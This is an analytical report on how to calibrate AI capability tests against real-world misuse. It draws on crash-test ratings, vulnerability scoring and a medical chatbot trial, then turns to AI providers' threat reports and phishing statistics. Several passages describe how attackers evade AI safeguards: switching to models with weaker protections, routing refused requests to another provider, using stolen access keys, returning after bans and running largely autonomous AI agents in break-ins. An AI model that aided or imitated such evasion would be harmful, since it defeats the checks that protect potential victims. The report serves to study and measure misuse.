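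The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, runs its own tests and rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its frontal offset test, only part of the car's front takes the impact. According to *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, in head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the driver of a good vehicle had about 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of a poor one. The confidence limits were wide, from 28% to 91%. The figure is not directly comparable with Kahane's, because a reduction looks larger in odds than in risk when deaths are common, as they are in a sample of fatal crashes.

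By 2012 virtually all new cars earned a good rating on that test, so the ratings no longer distinguished between them, but people still died in frontal crashes. To address those deaths, IIHS added a test in which a smaller part of the front takes the impact (*Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). Researchers checked the new ratings by dividing driver deaths by the number of police-reported frontal crashes (*IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact*). After adjusting for the driver, the type and weight of the vehicle and the number of vehicles involved, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal impact than drivers of those rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though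 the 5% could have been due to chance.

Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) reports a 70% lower risk of death in driver's-side crashes for vehicles rated good in the institute's side-impact test, among vehicles that all had side airbags. The reduction in deaths associated with a good rating therefore differs between tests, so each test needs to be compared with field data on the kind of crash it imitates.

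### Scoring software flaws

Computer security is closer to AI misuse than car safety is, because hackers choose which software flaws to attack. Organisations add tens of thousands of newly found flaws a year to a public catalogue called the CVE list. Companies fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month, so they have to decide which to fix first.

The widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. The score depends mainly on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, whether a user has to do something for it to work, and how much it could damage the secrecy, integrity or availability of data (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). A score of 7 or more counts as high and 9 or more as critical. CVSS does not estimate whether anyone will attack the flaw, and most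 flaws are never attacked.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores daily. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, explain how they built the third version.

The EPSS team began with 192,035 published flaws and collected 1,477 facts about each. These included the software's vendor, the flaw's age and type, the words in its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code for exploiting it. The inputs also included the components of the CVSS score, so EPSS takes technical severity into account.

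The outcome data came from four organisations with worldwide networks of sensors that detect attacks on computers. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the total. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw. In terms of the product H = N × p × h, the outcome data show whether any attempts took place, but not whether they succeeded or how much damage they did.

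Jacobs and colleagues trained the model with gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the final version on a year of data ending in October 2022, used it to score every flaw as of 1 December, and then checked which flaws the sensors recorded over the next 30 days. Because the test period came after the training period, the model could not have learned the outcomes in advance.

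A probability is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues sorted the flaws into groups by predicted probability, and found that the share attacked in each group closely matched the prediction. They also calculated the Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of flaws, pᵢ is the probability predicted for flaw i, and oᵢ is 1 if the sensors recorded an attempt and 0 if they did not. EPSS scored 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Attacks are rare, so even a forecast that treated every flaw alike would have scored close to 0. Almost 8,000 flaws were attacked that month, about 4% of the total, and predicting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's error was roughly 60% lower than that.

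A company needs to know how many flaws it must fix to deal with most of those under attack. The developers compared EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. For each version of EPSS, they chose the cut-off that covered about the same share of attacked flaws as the rule did. The figures for version 4 come from *Introducing EPSS v4*, an announcement by Empirical Security, which now develops the system.

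| Version and rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 3 test: CVSS 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| Version 3 test: EPSS | 7.3% | 82% |
| Version 4 test: CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Version 4 test: EPSS | 6% | about 75% |

With version 4, 47% of the flaws a company fixed would have been under attack in the following month, compared with 6% under the CVSS rule. The CVSS rule is a weak baseline, though, because the group that maintains CVSS advises against ranking flaws by its basic score alone.

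The current version of EPSS, the fifth, was released on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% gain over version 4 on a measure of how well the system ranks attacked flaws above the rest. The score rose from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data, where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. The announcement has no new comparison with CVSS, so the eightfold saving in work is a result for version 4. The system needs new versions, since version 3 became slightly less accurate over its two years of use. A crash-test result for an unchanged car, by contrast, does not go out of date when other drivers learn something new.

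In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested version 4 independently, by checking whether high-scoring flaws were later added to the American cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws it knows attackers have used. For flaws published between March and December 2025, they reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication, took the top 5% under each system, and counted how many of the flaws CISA added over the next 180 days were in each group. Of the 40 flaws CISA added, the EPSS group included 16 and the CVSS group 5. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, however, the CVSS group included 4 of 11 and the EPSS group 3.

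These small numbers depend partly on luck. So many flaws shared a CVSS score of 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule decided which flaws filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. A different rule could have raised the CVSS total to 9, still well short of 16, but in the 2026 group it could have put either system ahead. Neither list included 21 of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group. The test also left out the 92 flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30, more than twice the 40 that remained to be predicted.

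### What the sensors miss

CERT/CC (2022), a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that version 2 of EPSS defined its outcome misleadingly. In its view, "exploited in the wild" really meant that a sensor had raised an alert on the network of a customer of one of two security companies. Such sensors recognise only attacks that match a signature, a pattern somebody has written for them to look for, and only about 10% of catalogued flaws had one. Attacks on the rest could never enter the data. EPSS also gave low scores to some flaws in internet-connected devices that attackers were known to be exploiting. And a flaw that attackers discover first, perhaps with the help of AI, has no score until it gets a catalogue entry.

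Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits in version 3. They add that the sensors mainly monitor the public-facing edges of networks, so they are less suited to detecting attacks on industrial equipment, vehicles or medical devices. The sensors also can't tell criminals from researchers who probe networks for legitimate reasons, although the developers believe researchers account for little of the activity.

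Good calibration results cannot answer the objection, because the same sensors supply both the training data and the test data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers use 100 out of 1,000 flaws and the sensors detect attacks on 40. A model that predicts an average probability of 4% will appear perfectly calibrated, although the true figure is 10%. The developers saw something like this when they added malware records to version 4 and the scores shifted. Empirical Security's *EPSS* suggests that the new data probably explain the shift, since the probabilities depend on the activity used to train the system.

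Different records of attacks can disagree widely. In December 2022 the sensors recorded attempts on 53.2% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, but those targeted flaws made up only 5.9% of all flaws with recorded attempts. CISA lists only flaws that matter to the American government or critical infrastructure and that have a fix or workaround. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list, with 4,599 entries to CISA's 1,513, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). A score could therefore be well calibrated against one of these records and poorly calibrated against another.

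Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them. A company that waited for a high score would therefore often act too late. The scores could still be accurate. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of attack, attackers will use about 100 of them, none of which looked likely beforehand.

In 2025 the American standards agency NIST proposed a way to estimate which flaws attackers have probably used already. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, calculate it from a flaw's past EPSS scores. If e₁ is the score at the start of the first 30-day period after EPSS began scoring the flaw, e₂ the score at the start of the second, and so on to the latest period t, the probability that sensors have observed an attack at some point is:

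LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₜ)

The product is the chance that nobody exploited the flaw in any period, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody did in at least one. If the latest period is incomplete, Mell and Spring reduce its score in proportion. They regard the result as a minimum because EPSS does not raise a flaw's score after an attack, even though an attacked flaw is more likely to be attacked again. In one of their examples, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in never scored above 0.16, but over 20 periods its probability of past exploitation reached 0.70.

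The sum of these probabilities across all flaws is the number expected on a complete list of exploited flaws. Maintainers of a real list could compare it with their own count to see how much they are missing. For the 66,125 flaws scored only by version 3, the expected number in January 2025 was 1,006, or 1.5%. Including flaws published up to 13 months earlier raised the share to 4.7%. Attackers had had longer to exploit these older flaws, but the estimates for them also relied on the less accurate version 2.

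NIST has not been able to measure the new metric's accuracy because the necessary attack records aren't public, and it has asked companies to share theirs. Small errors in the monthly probabilities could build up. A flaw with a true monthly probability of 1% has an 18% chance of attack over 20 periods, but if EPSS estimates the monthly figure at 3%, the formula gives 46%, which is far too high for a figure meant to be a minimum. The metric also doesn't account for attacks that the sensors miss. Mell and Spring say they are estimating observed exploitation as a proxy for exploitation that nobody can see.

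### Medical chatbots with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, makes a similar comparison for an ordinary use of AI. Language models do very well on medical licensing exams, and the study tested whether this helps people without medical training. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. A second group of doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The Oxford-led team then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

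Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose correctly about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

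The ability was lost at two points in the conversations. The chatbots failed to mention a relevant condition in about a quarter to a third of them, often because users had left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users also failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions from the wrong ones.

For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's score on exam questions about the same topic with its users' results. The exam score was higher in 26 cases, but the two were largely uncorrelated. Simulated participants, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

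The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial also measured decisions, not health, so it covers only some of the steps between a test result and a health outcome. Even over those steps, the success rate in naming a condition fell by almost two-thirds.

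### Why AI misuse is harder to check

All these studies had a known denominator. The American government records every fatal crash, the CVE list includes flaws that nobody attacks, and Bean and colleagues decided how many responses to collect. An AI company knows how many accounts it has, but not how many belong to attackers. Kahane could separate the danger of each crash from the number of crashes, but analysts cannot do the same for attempts at misuse without knowing the number of attackers. The equivalent of a head-on collision would be one attacker trying the same task on the same target with two models, which hardly ever happens outside an experiment.

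The main crash study also covered 792 cars, and EPSS almost 200,000 flaws, whereas there are few leading AI models. Analysts could get more data points by comparing types of misuse within a model, much as EPSS compares flaws, to see whether criminals use the model most for the tasks on which it scores best. But the result would depend on what criminals want as well as on what the model can do.

Finally, someone other than the tester usually recorded the outcome. Police record road deaths without consulting crash ratings, and CISA does not need an EPSS score to list a flaw as exploited. With AI, often only the company that tests a model can see how people misuse it, and independent records kept by victims, insurers and the police rarely name a model.

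## What AI providers' records of misuse show

AI companies publish threat reports that share some of what they know about the misuse of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the most detailed figures, while Google and OpenAI mostly describe individual cases.

### From a flagged conversation to a recorded case

Anthropic scans activity on its models with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Its investigators also follow leads from enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's description of how they work. The investigators review the activity to find out what the user was doing and how, identify the person or group responsible where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved.

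Misuse can go unrecorded at any of these steps. A classifier may miss it, or investigators may be busy with something more serious. The user's purpose may also be unclear, since security staff testing their own systems make many of the same requests as hackers.

Investigators compare hacking cases by classifying them with ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It divides attacks into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting into a network or stealing data), and techniques, the means of achieving them. For its study of banned accounts, Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to the catalogue. Its counts of techniques therefore depend partly on how detailed the summaries were.

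### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the users used AI for all 14 tactics in the catalogue and for 482 techniques. The data set contains 13,873 observations.

The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) confirms that these accounts are only a subset of those banned in that period. Someone who spends weeks developing malware leaves more detail to classify than someone who asks two questions, so the sample probably overrepresents persistent attackers. The study also gives no total for bans or active accounts, so the 832 cases cannot be turned into a rate.

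Some of the study's percentages are shares of actors and others are shares of observations, and the two can differ widely. For example, 54 of the 832 actors (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement (going from one computer to another inside a victim's network), but lateral movement made up only 0.7% of observations. The average account contributed about 17 observations, most of them about more common activities. Reading 0.7% as the share of actors would understate that share by a factor of nine.

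Actors used AI much more often for early-stage work than for the later stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues found that 67.3% of actors used AI to develop malware and 84.4% used it to avoid detection. Four later-stage tactics, including lateral movement and data theft, together made up 8.7% of observations.

The average of 17 observations per account is close to the median number of different techniques, which was 16. This suggests that the researchers counted each technique about once per account, however many times the attacker used it. If so, an attacker who tried to steal data from one company would be recorded the same way as one who tried it on a hundred.

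The study gave every account a risk score. Its most striking result is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. This rise of 22.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the accounts were divided evenly between the two periods, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 16 to 29 points.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also see a real change in behaviour, because attackers asked for more help with work inside networks they had already broken into. Searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9% more common, and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But these shifts are modest, the most common techniques hardly changed, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

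A small change in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an increase of about 6 points in the average would explain the whole rise. Any change in how Anthropic found, chose or scored accounts could have an effect of that size.

The choice of accounts could even produce the rise without an increase in the number of dangerous attackers. Suppose the first half of the sample contained 100 higher-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones, or 33% higher-risk. If investigators then spent less time on minor cases, the second half might contain 100 higher-risk accounts and only 79 low-risk ones. The share would rise to 56%, although the number of higher-risk accounts had not changed. A rising share therefore does not establish Guru and colleagues' conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is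 growing, though it may well be true.

### A risk score that includes the model's ability

Anthropic calls its measure the AI Risk Enablement Score. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's malicious intent is, the user's technical sophistication, efforts to evade detection and other intelligence about the user. Claude grades the sophistication from the user's prompts and use of tools.
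- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how capable the model is of enabling the harm requested, and how risky the interface is. Interfaces that let a model act automatically receive the most points.
- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences that investigators attribute to AI, along with scores from the company's safety classifiers.

A score like this may help investigators decide which accounts to examine first. Using it to calibrate a capability test would be partly circular, because the vulnerability part already contains a judgment of the model's capability. Let C be a model's result on a capability test, and S the risk score, which is the sum of threat (T), vulnerability (V) and impact (I). Then:

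cov(C, S) = cov(C, T) + cov(C, V) + cov(C, I)

The middle term should be positive by design. In the extreme case where V tracked C perfectly and the three parts were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation between the test and the risk score would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if stronger models did not attract worse attackers or do more damage. An analyst might take that correlation as evidence that the test predicts harm.

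The same problem makes the rise in risk over the year harder to interpret. A hypothetical attacker might score 15 for threat, 12 for vulnerability and 10 for impact, a total of 37. A year later, the same requests to a better model might raise vulnerability to 20 and the total to 45. If the medium band started at 40, the account would move into it without any change in what the attacker did or achieved.

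Guru and colleagues dealt with a similar overlap when they asked whether skilled attackers score higher. They removed technical sophistication from the score, which barely changed the ranking of the 832 accounts, and found that it correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). For calibration, analysts would also have to remove vulnerability. Impact would still be an imperfect outcome measure because it includes potential consequences, and an investigator may expect worse ones from a model known to be powerful. A count of accounts linked to confirmed break-ins would be cruder but more independent of the test.

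Counting techniques would be a poor substitute. The only attacker the study describes as reaching the maximum score of 100 ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. This attacker used 30 techniques, no more than several low-risk actors did. The campaign was more dangerous because an AI agent carried out many stages of the attack in sequence with little human direction. ATT&CK has no category for that, even though all 13,873 observations fit its catalogue.

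### What the three companies report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and propaganda. Unlike the account study, it presents the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so it shows what attackers can do but not how often they do it.

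For hacking, the September report tries to assess uplift, defined as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without, from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. In one breach, attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another case, a lone political activist broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. That success rate of at least 33% is a rare field estimate of p in the product H = N × p × h. But it comes from one attacker whom Anthropic selected for being notable, and nobody knows how many of the 14 the activist could have entered without AI. The investigators compare such operations with the skilled teams they would once have required, which is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

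The report also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so a metric that counted only autonomous attacks would have missed them.

Google has evidence from victims as well as from its own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reviews misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools each quarter. The September edition draws on the company's defence of its own platforms, its tracking of known attackers, and investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business (Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026)). In one investigation, Mandiant found that an attacker had used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Such investigations give more direct evidence of the results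 of misuse than account bans do. However, Mandiant investigates incidents that somebody has noticed, and calculating a rate from its cases would require the total number of incidents it examined.

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. In the title of the next edition, published on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that the use of AI agents had crossed a significant threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. It also reports that attackers currently favour speed over stealth, which leaves plenty of traces, and that Google expects them to become stealthier. If they do, a smaller share of attacks may be detected, and the number recorded could fall even as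 the actual number rises.

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says it is now safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some way (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If so, the share of attackers who use AI can't rise further as AI becomes more capable, and a useful metric would have to record what they use it for.

OpenAI's recent reports focus on influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI's previous report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of accounts that probably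 originated in China, and also does not give the number of accounts.

These reports do include some information about outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In the lowest, content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. OpenAI placed the Chinese activity in Category One. It placed the Russian campaign in Category Five, the first operation it had rated that high, because the campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Using the same scale makes cases from different companies easier to compare, but the scale measures how far a message travelled, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

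The Russian case also shows that an analyst could easily credit AI with too much. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). So although this campaign had the greatest known impact, ChatGPT may have contributed little to that impact. The logs also contained false claims of success. CNA notes that the operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI compared their claims with outside evidence and could not confirm all of them.

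All three companies publish cases, but a case may be an account, a cluster of accounts, an attacker or an incident. The difference is largest for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, often without permission. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Anthropic attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to one Chinese company, Alibaba. That is about six times the number of accounts in the whole study of hackers. If a provider included distillation in its misuse accounts per million, changes in the number of hackers would barely affect the figure.

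A single account can also serve many users. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller who passed on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so counting accounts would treat all of them as one user.

### No cases from the strongest models

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable model classes. The attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

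Attackers might still benefit from the stronger models. Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public, and Fable has stricter safeguards. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities through distillation, then switched to an Opus model and a rival company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Some misuse of Fable may also have escaped detection. An analyst who recorded Fable as having a high test score and no misuse might wrongly conclude that capability makes models safer, as in the earlier example of two imaginary models with different safeguards.

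The alternative is to leave the strongest models out and extrapolate from the others. Suppose investigators confirm 2 break-ins per 100 misuse accounts for a model that scores 40 on a hacking test, and 4 for a model that scores 60 (all invented numbers). If break-ins increase by 2 for every 20 points, the forecast for a model that scores 100 is 8 per 100 accounts. If they double every 20 points, the forecast is 16. The data fit both patterns equally well. The strongest model may also be able to do something that the others cannot, in which case neither forecast would be much use.

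### Correcting for classifier errors

Even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading picture of misuse, because nearly all accounts are innocent. Its sensitivity is the share of misusing accounts that it flags, which is the detection rate of this first step. Its specificity is the share of innocent accounts that it correctly leaves alone. If π is the true share of accounts involved in misuse, then:

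flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is misuse that the classifier catches, and the second is false alarms. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical case, a classifier with 60% sensitivity flags 3,000 of a million accounts (0.3%). The number of accounts actually involved in misuse then depends almost entirely on the classifier's specificity.

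| Specificity | False alarms | Misusing accounts caught | All misusing accounts | True share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 997 | 2,003 | 3,339 | 0.33% |
| 99.8% | 1,997 | 1,003 | 1,672 | 0.17% |
| 99.7% | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the classifier's specificity is 99.8%, two-thirds of the flagged accounts are innocent, and if it is 99.7%, all of them are. At 99.6%, the formula would give a negative number, which would mean that at least one of the inputs was wrong. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, a provider would have to run the classifier on about 38,000 accounts that it knew to be innocent.

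Investigating the flagged accounts is easier. If investigators correctly confirm misuse in 1,003 of the 3,000, the provider can estimate the total number of misusing accounts without knowing the specificity. It divides 1,003 by the sensitivity, 0.6, to get 1,672. This is one reason confirmed cases are a better metric than raw flags.

The provider still needs to know the classifier's sensitivity, which depends on cases that nobody has seen. In the middle row of the table, the classifier misses 669 misusing accounts among the 997,000 it does not flag. If investigators read 10,000 of those accounts at random, they could expect to find about seven cases of misuse after reading the conversations of more than 9,990 innocent people. Sensitivity also varies between attackers, because skilled ones try harder to look harmless, and it may change with each update to the classifier.

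The formula can't correct the figure of 832 in Anthropic's account study because it requires the share of all accounts that a classifier flagged. The researchers instead chose accounts by how much detail was available.

### Misuse outside the logs

Correcting a provider's logs cannot recover activity they never recorded, including most use of open-weight models, which people can download and run privately. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. ITPro describes a Chinese-linked group that ran a model inside cloud systems it had broken into, during a campaign against American medical facilities. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya infers that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers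 have the most reason to avoid monitored models.

Better safeguards can push more misuse to places where the provider can't see it. In an invented example, 100 attackers use a company's model until it tightens its safeguards. Of these, 40 carry on, 45 switch to an open-weight model and 15 give up. The company records a 60% fall in misuse, but total misuse has fallen by only 15%. Anthropic found one service that switched models automatically, sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

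Attackers also divide their work between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, and Help Net Security describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that could use Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Each provider may see only a part that looks harmless. Anthropic reports that a network of dating apps presented AI characters as real people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 Claude-powered characters talked to at least 25,000 users, while another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers and a third model edited pictures. No single conversation revealed the deception or how the operators made money from it.

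Splitting work in this way can make a count of operations too high or too low. If the three companies involved all detected the network and added their totals together, one operation would be counted three times. If none of them saw enough to recognise it, it would not be counted at all. Splitting work also complicates attribution, because a successful attack that used three models cannot simply be assigned to the one whose developer reported it.

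According to Anthropic, one campaign ran for a month entirely on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Banned users also come back. One operator regained access within days of a ban in May 2026 and soon had new subscriptions under new identities. An analyst who treated every new account as a new attacker would count these users more than once, and would see an apparent rise in misuse whenever the company banned them faster.

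### Privacy, outside checks and legal duties

Some customers pay for or negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. This protects business secrets and personal information, but it also limits what investigators can review later. Anthropic found that a platform serving researchers in countries where the company does not offer its models used such an arrangement to hide the content of their requests. The company argues that it needs to retain at least some data to offer its most powerful biological capabilities safely. Retaining more data would improve the record of misuse but reduce privacy and confidentiality for every other customer.

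This conflict is stronger for outside researchers, since companies can hardly hand over users' conversations. Companies could share only the results, as Anthropic did when it published anonymised data on the techniques in its account study. For calibration, the most helpful figures would be the number of accounts examined and the number confirmed as misusing the system, for each model and month, with the definition of misuse held constant. A provider could calculate these figures itself and let an auditor check a sample.

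Outside auditors can also test a provider's monitoring directly by setting up accounts that imitate misuse and counting how many the provider finds. If it found 30 out of 50, its detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 72%. A provider with 1,000 confirmed cases could then estimate a true total of roughly 1,400 to 2,200. The estimate would apply only to misuse similar to what the auditor imitated, and real attackers may be better or worse at hiding than auditors.

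Journalists and campaigners already provide a less systematic check on how well companies detect misuse. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. A tip about misuse that a company had missed is evidence about its detection rate, especially if the company publishes how many of its cases began with a tip.

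The European Union and California require AI companies to report only serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For misuse, the California law mainly covers catastrophic harm, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

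Such reports could add valuable data on outcomes, because they start from harm and require the company to look for the model's role in it. But failed attacks and small frauds will mostly fall below the reporting thresholds. Neither law requires companies to publish how many accounts they ban for misuse or what share of misuse their monitors detect.

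## What victims, investigators and criminal forums reveal

AI companies can see someone ask for help with an attack, but they rarely learn what happened to the target. Police, insurers and forensic investigators start from the damage. Researchers who read criminal forums can also learn about people who use models that nobody monitors. Phishing, in which criminals pose as someone trustworthy to get passwords, money or access to a network, is a good test of this outside evidence because researchers predicted that AI would affect it, and their prediction can be checked against crime statistics.

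### Phishing after ChatGPT

Chatbots write fluent, persuasive messages in many languages. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites two 2024 studies by Heiding and colleagues showing that they can write phishing emails. One of the studies also found that automating phishing has a fairly large up-front cost but would probably be profitable in many cases, especially for criminals who target large numbers of people. An analyst with only these results would have expected phishing to surge after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

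Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, looked for that surge in two sets of figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects complaints from victims, found no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, saw phishing rise gradually until March 2023, then drop suddenly and stay roughly level into late 2024. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names.

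Freenom's closure makes it hard to measure AI's effect on phishing. If AI raised phishing by 20% and the loss of free domains cut it by 40% (both figures are invented), phishing would fall by 28% (1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72), and an analyst who didn't know about the closure would conclude that AI had no effect. Counting only attacks from domains that Freenom never supplied would remove part of the problem. But criminals who lost their free domains probably moved to others, so this count would overstate AI's effect.

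Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if closing one domain service reduced phishing so sharply, writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. For example, a hypothetical gang that can write messages for 1,000 campaigns a month but get domains for only 100 will run 100 campaigns. A chatbot that lets it write ten times as much doesn't change that number, but losing the domains for 40 campaigns cuts it to 60. In the product H = N × p × h, the email trials provide information about p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but people expected a surge in N, the number of attempts.

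The trials may also have measured the wrong kind of quality. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on anyone else. A more convincing email could therefore make such a scam less profitable.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a similar gap between ability and risk when they tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical questions a hacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. The researchers nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, because the help mostly speeds up known techniques and its users still need expertise. That rating may be reasonable, but they did not check it against incidents.

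### Rival explanations and newer figures

The phishing numbers may also have stayed flat because criminals were slow to adopt AI, victims did not report the additional attacks, or AI increased the harm from each message rather than the number of messages.

Slow adoption, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention themselves, was a reasonable explanation for 2023 but is less convincing now. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, using records from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon had earlier found that the use of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as the year before. Verizon infers that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

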